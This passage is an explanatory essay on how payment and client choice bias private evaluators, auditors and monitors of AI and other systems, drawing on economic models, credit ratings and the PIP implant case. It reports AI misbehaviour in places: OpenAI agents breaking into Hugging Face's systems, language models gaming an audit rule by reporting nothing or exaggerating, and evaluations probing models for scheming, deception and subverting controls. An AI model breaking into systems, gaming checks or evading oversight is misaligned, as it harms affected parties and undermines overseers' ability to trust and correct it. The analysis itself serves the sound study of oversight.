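# Incentives of private contractors that monitor, audit or evaluate AI and other systems

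## Who hires private evaluators and what they are asked to report

A private evaluator is a firm or nonprofit that monitors, audits or tests a system it does not own and reports what it finds. Examples include accountants who audit company books, laboratories that certify electrical goods and contractors that run traffic cameras for cities. This work is new in artificial intelligence. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. By GPT-5, these tests covered, among other things, how long a model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers and how well it could attack computer systems.

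Most people who depend on an evaluator's findings cannot repeat the test. A legislator has no access to an unreleased model, and a hospital buying software has neither the staff nor the time. How far they should trust the report depends partly on who chose the evaluator, how it earns its money, what else it depends on and what its contract allows it to publish. Any of these can push an evaluator to report too much or too little. Some of the best measurements of these effects come from older inspection industries, where researchers have decades of audits to study.

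### The four parties

Every evaluation involves four roles. The evaluator checks the system or conduct of the evaluated party, which may be a company, agency or person. The payer funds the work. The report's users are the people who rely on it, such as customers, regulators, directors or the public. One organisation usually fills more than one of these roles.

OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, began a pilot in early December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce staff work inside OpenAI and review the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend). Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. A safety committee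 of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, while the public receives a version that omits results on models OpenAI keeps for internal use.

OpenAI therefore fills one role entirely and parts of two others. It also has a say in choosing the evaluators, a power that any of the four parties could hold. Transluce picks its team, but OpenAI must approve each member before work starts.

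The party that pays for an evaluation is often not the one being evaluated. A city pays a traffic-camera operator and uses its records to fine drivers, who have no say in the contract. A foundation can fund a study of a company that never asked for one. Payers differ in whether they would rather hear about many problems or few. A company paying for its own audit usually hopes for few, while a city collecting fines may not mind many.

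### People who test AI, and AI that watches

The term "evaluation" covers two different services. In one, people test AI systems or audit the companies that build them. In the other, a firm runs AI that monitors people or other systems.

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning whether they covertly work against their developers' intentions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and then publish two reports. The team will investigate whether training gives a model reasons to subvert the controls on it, whether tests can provoke it into doing so, whether this happens when OpenAI's staff use models internally, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

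Some engagements examine the company as well as the model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR wrote the public version.

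Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), offers something closer to monitoring. Its researchers will use the firm's software platform at OpenAI to watch models while they train and trace unwanted behaviour to its source. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought this looked much like ordinary contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. Goodfire is a mixed case because it provides both people and software. Purer cases of monitoring include a camera system that flags weapons in a school corridor, or a program that scans employees' messages for fraud.

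Firm numbers are easier to find for monitoring than for audits, in large part because the two services produce different records. Monitoring software produces many alerts, perhaps thousands a month, and anyone willing to check a sample can work out how often the software is right. An audit produces one or two long documents full of judgement, and there may never be a second audit of the same thing to compare.

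Human evaluators now hand much of their reading to AI, so their audits are subject to the AI's errors. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the quoted words are the investigators' own.

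### False alarms, misses and precision

A false alarm is a report of a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a real problem that the evaluator does not report. Precision is the share of an evaluator's alerts or findings that are real.

Suppose a contractor's software reviews 10,000 work sessions by an AI agent, and in 20 of them the agent tried to enter a system that was off limits. The software raises 60 alerts, of which 15 are correct, so there are 45 false alarms and 5 misses, and the precision is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The contractor then resets the software to raise an alert only on very strong evidence, and it raises 10 alerts, of which 9 are correct. Precision rises to 90%, which would help the contractor sell the software, but misses rise from 5 to 11.

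So precision alone is a poor guide to a monitor's quality. It is popular partly because the customer can measure it easily, by checking the alerts one by one. Counting the misses is harder, because in the first version of the example somebody would have to search the 9,940 sessions that raised no alert to find five.

Over-reporting means reporting problems that are not real, or making real ones look worse than the evidence shows. An evaluator who grades a genuine but trivial fault "critical" has over-reported without raising a false alarm. Under-reporting means failing to look for, record or disclose real problems, and the failure to look is the hardest of these to spot. An evaluator can under-report even when every sentence in the report is true. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers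 then take as an endorsement of the whole system.

Detectors raise false alarms and auditors run out of time even when everyone involved acts in good faith. The concern is that incentives bias these errors in one direction, so that they do not cancel out over many reports.

### How evaluators earn their money

Seven forms of payment cover most arrangements.

| Form of payment | How it works | Who typically uses it |
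|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | One agreed price for a defined job, whatever the result | Companies that commission an audit or a certificate |
| Hourly fee | The bill grows with the time spent | Companies that hire consultants, security testers or investigators |
| Subscription | A regular charge for a continuing service | Businesses, schools and public agencies that buy monitoring software |
| Payment per detection | A charge for each problem found, or a share of the money recovered | Public agencies and insurers that pursue overpayments; some camera contracts |
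| Bounty | An open offer to anyone who reports a valid problem | Software companies and AI developers looking for security flaws |
| Grant | A donor funds a project or the evaluator's general running costs | Foundations and governments that support nonprofits and academics |
| No payment but free access | The evaluated party supplies models, computing or workspace, and no fee | AI developers working with nonprofit labs, as in the Transluce pilot |

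Payment per detection and bounties are contingent fees, meaning that whether or how much the evaluator is paid depends on what it finds. The other five forms don't tie pay directly to findings, though an evaluator on a flat fee or a subscription still has to consider whether the client will renew. Arrangements often combine these forms. For example, a nonprofit may be funded by grants and also accept free computing from the company it is testing. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's terms for outside testers allow either funding or subsidised computing and prohibit payment that depends on whether the results are favourable.

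### The White House accord

Until autumn 2026, a large AI developer in the United States could treat outside evaluation as a matter of its own policy, and formally it still can. On 29 September, however, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Before the signing, public alarm had been rising over break-ins by OpenAI's agents and warnings from former employees of AI companies.

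Infosecurity Magazine summarises the four layers of control to which the signers committed. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing. An independent committee of the company's board will receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed. The commitments are not legally binding. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called them "morally binding".

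The September text had no dates, but deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish their work.

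The auditor arrives a month before the standards it would presumably test against, which is a little odd. It could spend January waiting for them, or it could help write them and later be assessing its own work. Desai says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny in this situation, when it has helped design the controls under review.

The auditor's task is also narrower than the word "safety" implies. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. The December statement is looser. It says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI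 accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Taken literally, that is a bigger job, closer to continuous monitoring than to an audit, and it is unclear from the two documents which one the companies have agreed to.

The accord has no rule on who selects or pays the auditors, though the verb "hire" in the December statement suggests that the company pays. An analysis in the National Law Review found no provision for the government to select or approve auditors, and no required qualifications, standard of independence, testing method or duty to publish. No federal agency checks the auditors' work or supervises the companies' compliance. Only a committee of the company's own board has a duty to read the reports. If a company does no more than the text requires, it will choose and pay its own evaluator and be the only reader of the results, and the public will have to rely on its account of how the audit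 went.

There are reasons to leave the accord this loose. The National Law Review analysis grants that an auditor can do meaningful work even when the company selects it, and notes that detailed government rules could go out of date very quickly. Government appointment would not guarantee a neutral evaluator either. Eastland reports that administration officials had been suspicious of the ideological leanings of the groups best placed to do these reviews, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An administration with those views might well have appointed different people. But Desai points out that, without a minimum standard, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the text of the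 accord supports her on this point.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both named outside evaluators since the accord was signed. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Both companies chose METR, which suggests the field is small. Both had promised independent evaluators before the accord existed, so the White House should not be credited with these appointments.

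It is unclear whether OpenAI's four agreements satisfy the accord. OpenAI has said that they support its commitments under it (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Thezvi objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a bit overstated, since Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests and Apollo will look at whether subversion would be detectable, and both bear on whether detection works. But the first round concentrates on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, while the accord's controls also cover biological and chemical threats. OpenAI replied to critics of the programme's scope that no standards yet exist for this kind of embedded evaluation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under the December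 timetable, a committee of OpenAI's board decides whether OpenAI has complied.

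## How payment changes what an evaluator reports

Tests often leave room for doubt. An AI model might give a false answer in 3 of 200 trials, and the evaluator has to judge whether the model lied or made a mistake. An odd entry in a company's accounts could be fraud or a typing error. The evaluator's report depends on both the evidence and what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. A small economic model separates these influences, using ideas that economists have applied to police and inspectors since the 1970s.

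### The reporting threshold

Suppose the evaluator has finished testing and thinks a problem is real with probability p. It can report the problem or keep quiet. Four amounts bear on the choice:

- b is the bonus it earns by reporting a problem, which is zero under a flat fee.
- L is the future business it loses by reporting.
- F is the penalty it expects if the report is false.
- M is the penalty it expects if the problem is real and it said nothing.

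F and M are expected penalties, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone discovers the error. If a false report carries a penalty of 100 but is discovered one time in ten, F is 10. Penalties include refunds, lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

An evaluator that reports gains b, loses L and, with probability 1 − p, turns out to be wrong and pays F. If it keeps quiet, it pays M with probability p. So reporting pays when

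b − L − (1 − p)F > −pM

which rearranges to

p > (F + L − b) / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold, or how likely a problem must seem before the evaluator is better off reporting it. In this example, F = 10 and M = 90, so a miss costs the evaluator nine times as much as a false alarm. The last three columns of the table assume that the evaluator has 100 suspicions spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1, of which 50 are real on average.

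| Bonus (b) | Lost business (L) | Threshold | Problems reported | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 45 | 0.55 | 45 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 95 | 45.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

A bonus of 10 covers the whole expected penalty for a false report, so the evaluator expects to lose nothing by reporting even its faintest suspicion. With a larger bonus, it would profit from reporting problems it knows do not exist. Lost business of 90 raises the threshold to 1, and a larger loss would lead the evaluator to conceal even a problem it is certain of.

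The evaluator that fears losing its client has the highest precision in the table, about 78%, compared with 55% for the evaluator with no money at stake. Customers who judge by precision would therefore prefer the first evaluator, despite its 15 misses.

Bonuses and lost business also offset each other, because they enter the formula only as L − b. A bonus of 45 would cancel lost business of 45 and return the threshold to 0.10. A contingent fee therefore causes over-reporting only if it outweighs the evaluator's incentives to stay silent.

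The size of the penalties matters as well as their ratio. If both are a tenth as large, so that F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold without a bonus or lost business is still 0.10, but lost business of 4.5 raises it to 0.55 and a bonus of 1 lowers it to zero. Small sums can therefore sway an evaluator whose errors are rarely discovered. Much of AI evaluation is probably in this position, since few outsiders can repeat the tests.

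Checking can distort reports even when payment does not. If the payer examines only the problems that the evaluator reports, nobody discovers a miss, so M falls to zero and the threshold in the first row rises from 0.10 to 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, when they asked language models which parts of a question had influenced their answers. Concentrating checks on the parts that a model called important gave it an incentive to call nothing important. Adding a bonus for each reported part that the researchers verified gave it an incentive to exaggerate irrelevant ones. The remedy was to reserve some checks that did not depend on what the model reported. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models almost always switched between reporting nothing and reporting truthfully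 as the rule changed. The models were describing their own answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about human evaluators, but the arithmetic of selective checking is the same for both.

### The threshold society would want

The penalties an evaluator faces may bear little relation to the harm its errors cause. If a false alarm causes harm A to everyone affected and a miss causes harm B, society would want a report whenever p exceeds A / (A + B). When a miss causes nine times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold is 0.10, and the evaluator in the table's first row reports exactly when it should.

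Now suppose the suspected fault would let an AI model help someone attack hospital networks. A false alarm delays the model's release at a cost of $1 million, while a miss does $99 million of damage on average, so the right threshold for reporting is 0.01. The same evaluator would not report any suspicion between 1% and 10%, even though nobody has paid it to stay quiet. A bonus of 9 would correct this, since (10 − 9) / 100 is 0.01.

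An evaluator can also report too readily. A school might think that accusing an honest pupil of cheating is as bad as letting a cheat escape, which puts the right threshold at 0.50. A monitoring firm that reports at 0.10 would then accuse many pupils who are probably innocent. Neutral pay is therefore not enough to make an evaluator report at the right threshold. The ratio of F to M must also match the ratio of the harms, and people will disagree about those harms. A delayed release mostly harms the developer, while a missed danger may mostly harm strangers.

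### Favours that the payer cannot see

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied an owner who relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. In his example, the worker makes parts, and a production engineer samples them and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the three, he can easily get the truth by paying the engineer the same amount whatever the report, so the engineer has no reason to lie.

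Tirole then lets the worker and the engineer make payments that the owner cannot see. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faulty parts, so both can gain by hiding the faults and sharing what the worker saves. In the example, the owner observes only delivery, so the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. If the owner can later observe some sign of quality, such as customers returning broken parts, the engineer's pay can depend on that.

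He expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money, and argued that long relationships make such collusion easier to sustain. He used this to explain why organisations bring in consultants and move civil servants between posts.

In the formula, a hidden payment for silence has the same effect as L. An evaluator that expects the client to renew after a mild report and go elsewhere after a harsh one has the same incentive as an engineer paid in cash to keep quiet, even if nobody has agreed to hide anything.

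### Rewards for each violation

One remedy is to make reporting pay better than silence. One option in Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) is to pay enforcers a wage high enough that nobody would risk the job for a bribe, and to charge them an entrance fee to recover the cost. The higher wage raises M, because an enforcer caught hiding a violation has more to lose.

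Their more radical proposal was to let private firms investigate offences and keep the fines. An offender facing a fine of 1,000 will pay at most 1,000 for silence, and an enforcer who keeps the fine will accept no less, so no bribe benefits both. Enforcers who lost a case would have to pay the defendant's legal costs, which supplies an F.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, pointed out that this scheme would produce too much enforcement even if every accusation were true. Suppose an offence does 100 of harm and the state catches one offender in ten. With a fine of 1,000, offenders pay an average of 100 per offence, which equals the harm, and the state saves money by catching only a few. A private enforcer who keeps the 1,000 has an incentive to catch more, and will spend far more on catching them than the public gains. The state could reduce this incentive by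 cutting the reward to 300, but bribery, the original problem, would then return, because any bribe between 300 and 1,000 would leave both the offender and the enforcer better off.

Competition increases this excess, although Landes and Posner find too much enforcement even when one private firm has a monopoly. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models a single enforcer whose pay depends on the number of detections. It builds on an earlier argument that such an enforcer may do less than it could, because effective deterrence would reduce its revenue. A contractor with no rivals and a fee for each detection would likewise lose revenue if the problems it detects disappeared.

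Landes and Posner also considered the risk that an enforcer who earns money from each conviction might invent offences, frame innocent people, tempt them into crime, or wait for an attempted crime to be completed because the fine would be larger. They saw no good reason to expect more of this from private enforcers than from the police. They thought framing an innocent person would usually be unprofitable, because evidence tends to favour whoever is telling the truth.

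This is reassuring only where the accused party can defend itself. An AI developer can usually rerun a test on its own model and publish a response. A driver with a camera ticket may have no evidence except memory, and contesting the ticket could cost more than paying it.

False reports also weaken the incentive to behave well. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) illustrates this with a numerical example. The fine is $10,000 and enforcers catch 11% of offenders, so without corruption, breaking the law would cost $1,100 on average. Corrupt enforcers accept a $7,000 bribe instead, which reduces the average cost to $770. They also extort $7,000 from 3.3% of innocent people by threatening to frame them. Obeying the law therefore costs $231 on average, and breaking it costs only $539 more. Likewise, a company gains less from fixing its AI system if evaluators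 will flag it anyway.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward is a compromise, because a high reward discourages bribery but encourages framing and extortion. Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, reply that a government can often avoid this trade-off by changing the fines too. In their model, an inspector who keeps the fines will overstate a factory's pollution, but only up to the point where the factory would rather appeal. If an appeal costs 10, refundable on success, the inspector can inflate the fine by up to 2.5 when appeals succeed 80% of the time, and by up to 10 when they succeed 50% of the time. The government can lower the official fine by the same amount, so that the factory pays the right amount in the end.

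That works for fines because money can offset an exaggeration. It would help much less in AI evaluation, where a hospital choosing software, for example, needs the report itself to be accurate.

### Flat fees and the effort to look

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator has already done the testing. Tirole's engineer, for example, could not choose how many parts to sample. Real evaluators decide how much testing to do, and more testing uses more of their staff time and computing.

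Suppose one system in 20 has a serious fault, and a thorough search always finds it. An evaluator that skips the search won't report a fault, because the probability of one, 0.05, is below its threshold of 0.10. A search has a 5% chance of finding a fault, and reporting that fault spares the evaluator the penalty M. With M = 90 and a flat fee, the search is worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 to the evaluator, which will search if doing so costs less than that. If reporting a fault would also lose it 45 in business, the search is worth only 0.05 × (90 − 45) = 2.25.

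If nobody ever discovers misses, M is zero and the evaluator gains nothing from searching, so any effort is a loss. In practice, searching could leave it worse off still, since an evaluator that finds a fault and conceals it probably runs a greater legal risk than one that never looked. The evaluated party may even pay the evaluator not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring, and so has nothing to misreport.

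A ban on contingent fees sets b to zero, which removes one source of bias but does not give the evaluator a reason to be diligent.

A bonus gives the evaluator a reason to search only if false reports are expensive. Suppose M stays at zero and F at 10, and the payer offers a bonus of 100 for each fault reported. A search would then be worth 5 to an evaluator that reports honestly. An evaluator that skipped the search and reported a fault in every system would collect 100 each time and expect to pay 9.5 in penalties, for a profit of 90.5. Blind reporting becomes profitable once the bonus passes 9.5, and a bonus of 9.5 makes a search worth less than half a unit. To get the evaluator to do a search that costs 5, the payer would need to raise F to about 105.

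*Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) analyses how to pay a pollution inspector who might take bribes and who also has to be induced to make an effort. It finds that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution, probably because the hope of a bribe motivates the inspector to catch the factory. Mookherjee and Png call bribery an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and argue for eliminating it. In their model, rewards motivate the inspector instead. Similarly, a payer that abolishes contingent fees has to find another way to make searching worthwhile.

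There is still a good argument for flat fees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without some of which the job is worthless. The builder can shift effort freely between speed and detail. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed. Under a flat fee the builder has no reason to favour either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the flat fee is best here, even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

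The quality of an evaluator's search is much harder to measure than the number of flaws it finds. A fee for each flaw would draw its staff towards flaws that are quick to find and away from slow work, such as establishing whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A flat fee avoids this, but the case for it assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because, up to a point, they enjoy it. The search model above leaves this out, so its predictions are too pessimistic for evaluators that are curious or conscientious. An evaluator that is neither will take the flat fee and do as little as possible.

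Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI developer could offer bounties for security flaws that anyone can reproduce, and pay a separate team a flat fee to investigate deception. Holmstrom and Milgrom would restrict that team's outside work more tightly than the bounty hunters', because limits on competing activities are most useful when the payer cannot measure performance on the main task.

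### What the model leaves out

Many evaluators report problems because they think it is their job. Such professional norms act like an addition to M, the cost of a miss. If conscience adds 60 to M and the lost business is 45, the threshold falls from 0.55 to 55 / 160, or 0.34. This is still well above the 0.06 that the same evaluator would apply with no business at stake. An evaluator is also usually an organisation, and the analyst who finds a problem may care much less about renewing the contract than the manager who signs the report.

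The model takes the probability p as given, but evaluators can make honest mistakes in estimating it. A poor test can leave a careful evaluator confident in a wrong answer, and no payment scheme will fix the test. Payment may also affect p itself. An evaluator who hopes to keep a client may sincerely judge the evidence to be weaker than it is, and would then not feel dishonest leaving it out of the report.

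An evaluator can also report a probability instead of a yes or no, such as a 20% chance of a serious fault, and let readers apply their own thresholds. This helps, but the evaluator can still report 10% when it believes the chance is 20%, and that would be hard to prove afterwards.

F and M leave out the case where no one can ever tell whether a report was right, and this omission is the hardest to repair. Much of AI evaluation has no agreed standard for what counts as a finding. Two competent teams could watch a model give a misleading answer and disagree about whether to call it deception, and a payer could hardly penalise either of them for a false report.

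*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models how financial auditors, who have long worked with ambiguous standards, might cope with them. A manager wants to report the highest possible value for an asset. The auditor has a preferred value between 1 and 9 and will accept anything within 1 of it. If she tells the manager that her figure is 5, he will report 6, the highest value she will accept. If she says only that it lies between 4 and 6, his best choice is 5, which she is sure to accept and which is closer to her own figure on average. Vague guidance thus prevents some inflated reports before the manager submits them.

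More than 99% of public companies in the United States receive a clean audit opinion. The threshold formula alone would suggest that auditors are afraid to lose clients, but Matsuno's model offers a more innocent explanation for part of that figure, which is that auditors had already steered managers towards acceptable accounts. He also finds that when managers have a strong incentive to inflate their reports, an auditor can give less guidance if she is more independent, meaning that it costs her less to reject a report.

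## When the evaluated company chooses and pays its evaluator

Public companies hire their own financial auditors, and companies that issue bonds hire the agencies that rate them. AI evaluation is moving in the same direction. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the organisations that assess AI generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator chosen and paid by the company it evaluates has reasons to under-report problems, even if nobody offers it a bribe or a bonus.

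### How a fixed fee can still produce a lenient report

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose it needs an outside report on whether its model would help someone build a weapon, and three competent evaluators are available. Each has a 40% chance of judging the evidence serious enough to report a problem. If the developer picks one at random, it gets a critical report 40% of the time. If it could learn all three verdicts before choosing, it could avoid a critical report unless all three found a problem, which would happen only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) if they judge independently.

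A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one for the verdict it is likely to give, a practice called auditor shopping. The developer rarely knows the verdict in advance, but it can read an evaluator's past reports and ask how the evaluator would grade various results. It can also quietly drop a strict evaluator, since, as Brundage and colleagues note, the public sometimes never learns who did the testing. Anthropic, itself a developer, called for safeguards against auditor shopping in its June 2026 policy framework, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers.

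Evaluators know that clients can hire someone else, and this affects the lost business, L, in the threshold formula. L is the value of future work multiplied by how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. Suppose a renewal is worth 90 and the penalties are the same as before (10 for a false alarm and 90 for a miss). If the client has almost nobody else to hire, a harsh report might raise the chance of losing the renewal by 10 percentage points. L is then 9, and the reporting threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.19. If there are many other evaluators and the chance rises by 50 points, L is 45 and the threshold is 0.55.

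Brundage and colleagues support a rule that an auditor's pay for a job must not depend on the result, but they say this is not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings.

The client also helps set the scope of the evaluation before testing begins. It might leave out models it uses only internally, or ask the evaluator to confirm that a safety procedure exists without trying to defeat it. An evaluator that objects could lose the contract before it has found anything to conceal.

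An evaluator can favor its client when interpreting ambiguous results. It might sincerely attribute a model's few false answers to confusion, but an audit can involve many such judgments. If there were 20, each evenly balanced, a neutral evaluator would call about 10 of them problems. An evaluator that always gave its client the benefit of the doubt would report none, and a reviewer who checked each decision individually would struggle to fault any of them.

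### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The best measurements of client payment come from credit ratings. A rating is an agency's opinion, on a scale from AAA down to D, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. They began charging the companies that issue the bonds in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports the fees that Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the two largest agencies, disclosed in 2008. Corporate issuers paid up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee depends on the size of the bond, not the rating, so a generous rating earns the agency nothing extra unless the issuer comes back with another bond.

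Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the same bond could carry a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during this period, and that they rose to match Moody's once S&P charged issuers too. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain why the gap closed, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

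The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds expected to bring it higher fees, where it had most to gain from pleasing the client, and for bonds of lower credit quality, where the client had most to gain from a better rating.

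The higher ratings after the switch to charging issuers might instead be better informed, because an agency with a contract sees non-public information about the borrower. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds some support for this. After the switch, the agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits.

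Both findings could be true, since an agency can learn more about a borrower and also inflate its rating. The pattern across bonds is inconclusive too, because private information is probably most valuable for weak borrowers, whose ratings were among those that rose. The charitable explanation, that the agency learns more, applies to AI in one respect. A developer that signs a contract usually also gives the evaluator inside access, whereas an uninvited evaluator may see only the public product.

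Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. This makes better information a less convincing explanation for their ratings, because if the agencies had merely come to know sound borrowers better, these firms should have defaulted less. The benefit was also larger for firms with stronger reasons to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these firms' bonds.

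Having investors pay for credit ratings again would not guarantee neutrality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research that found paying investors' holdings biased the ratings. Closer scrutiny by sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias.

### The PIP breast implants

Even an honest, careful rating can be wrong because it is a forecast, whereas a product certificate concerns something an inspector could physically examine. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system, but let PIP choose and pay the certifier. In 1997, PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

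TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between November 1998 and January 2008 and announced every one in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. A French court later sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

Women who had received the implants sued the certifier as well. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's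 Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it, and these rulings did not establish that it was lenient with PIP to keep the contract. The case does illustrate how much an audit with a narrow scope can miss. The 2017 ruling also has an unfortunate side effect, because a certifier that must investigate further only after seeing a warning sign can reduce that duty by checking less and so seeing fewer warning signs. The European Union has since made some unannounced audits compulsory.

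### Dependence on a few large clients

An evaluator with three customers has more to lose by annoying one of them than a certifier with thousands. This is why other professions watch revenue concentration, the share of a firm's income that comes from a single client. Brundage and colleagues give the usual warning level as 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, above which a reasonable outsider might doubt the firm's independence.

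If an evaluator worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned the same amount from each, each would provide 16.7% of its income. It would need seven equal clients to bring each one's share below 15%, and eleven to bring it below 10%. Real contracts differ in size, so the largest client's share would usually be higher. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, because the frontier is by definition a small part of the industry.

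An evaluator can also stay within a limit on the share of its income from one developer by earning more elsewhere. Under a 10% limit, an evaluator with a $2 million contract needs total fees of at least $20 million. A big accounting firm or testing laboratory easily earns that much, but a specialist that only studies deception in frontier models probably can't. A strict limit could therefore shift work to firms that know less about it.

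The limit can also make a large firm look more independent than it is. The partner who runs its AI practice might get most of her income from one developer that provides very little of the firm's revenue. If she signs the report, the relevant L is hers. A limit on each practice's dependence on one client would address this, though it would be even harder to meet.

### The case for and against licensed verifiers

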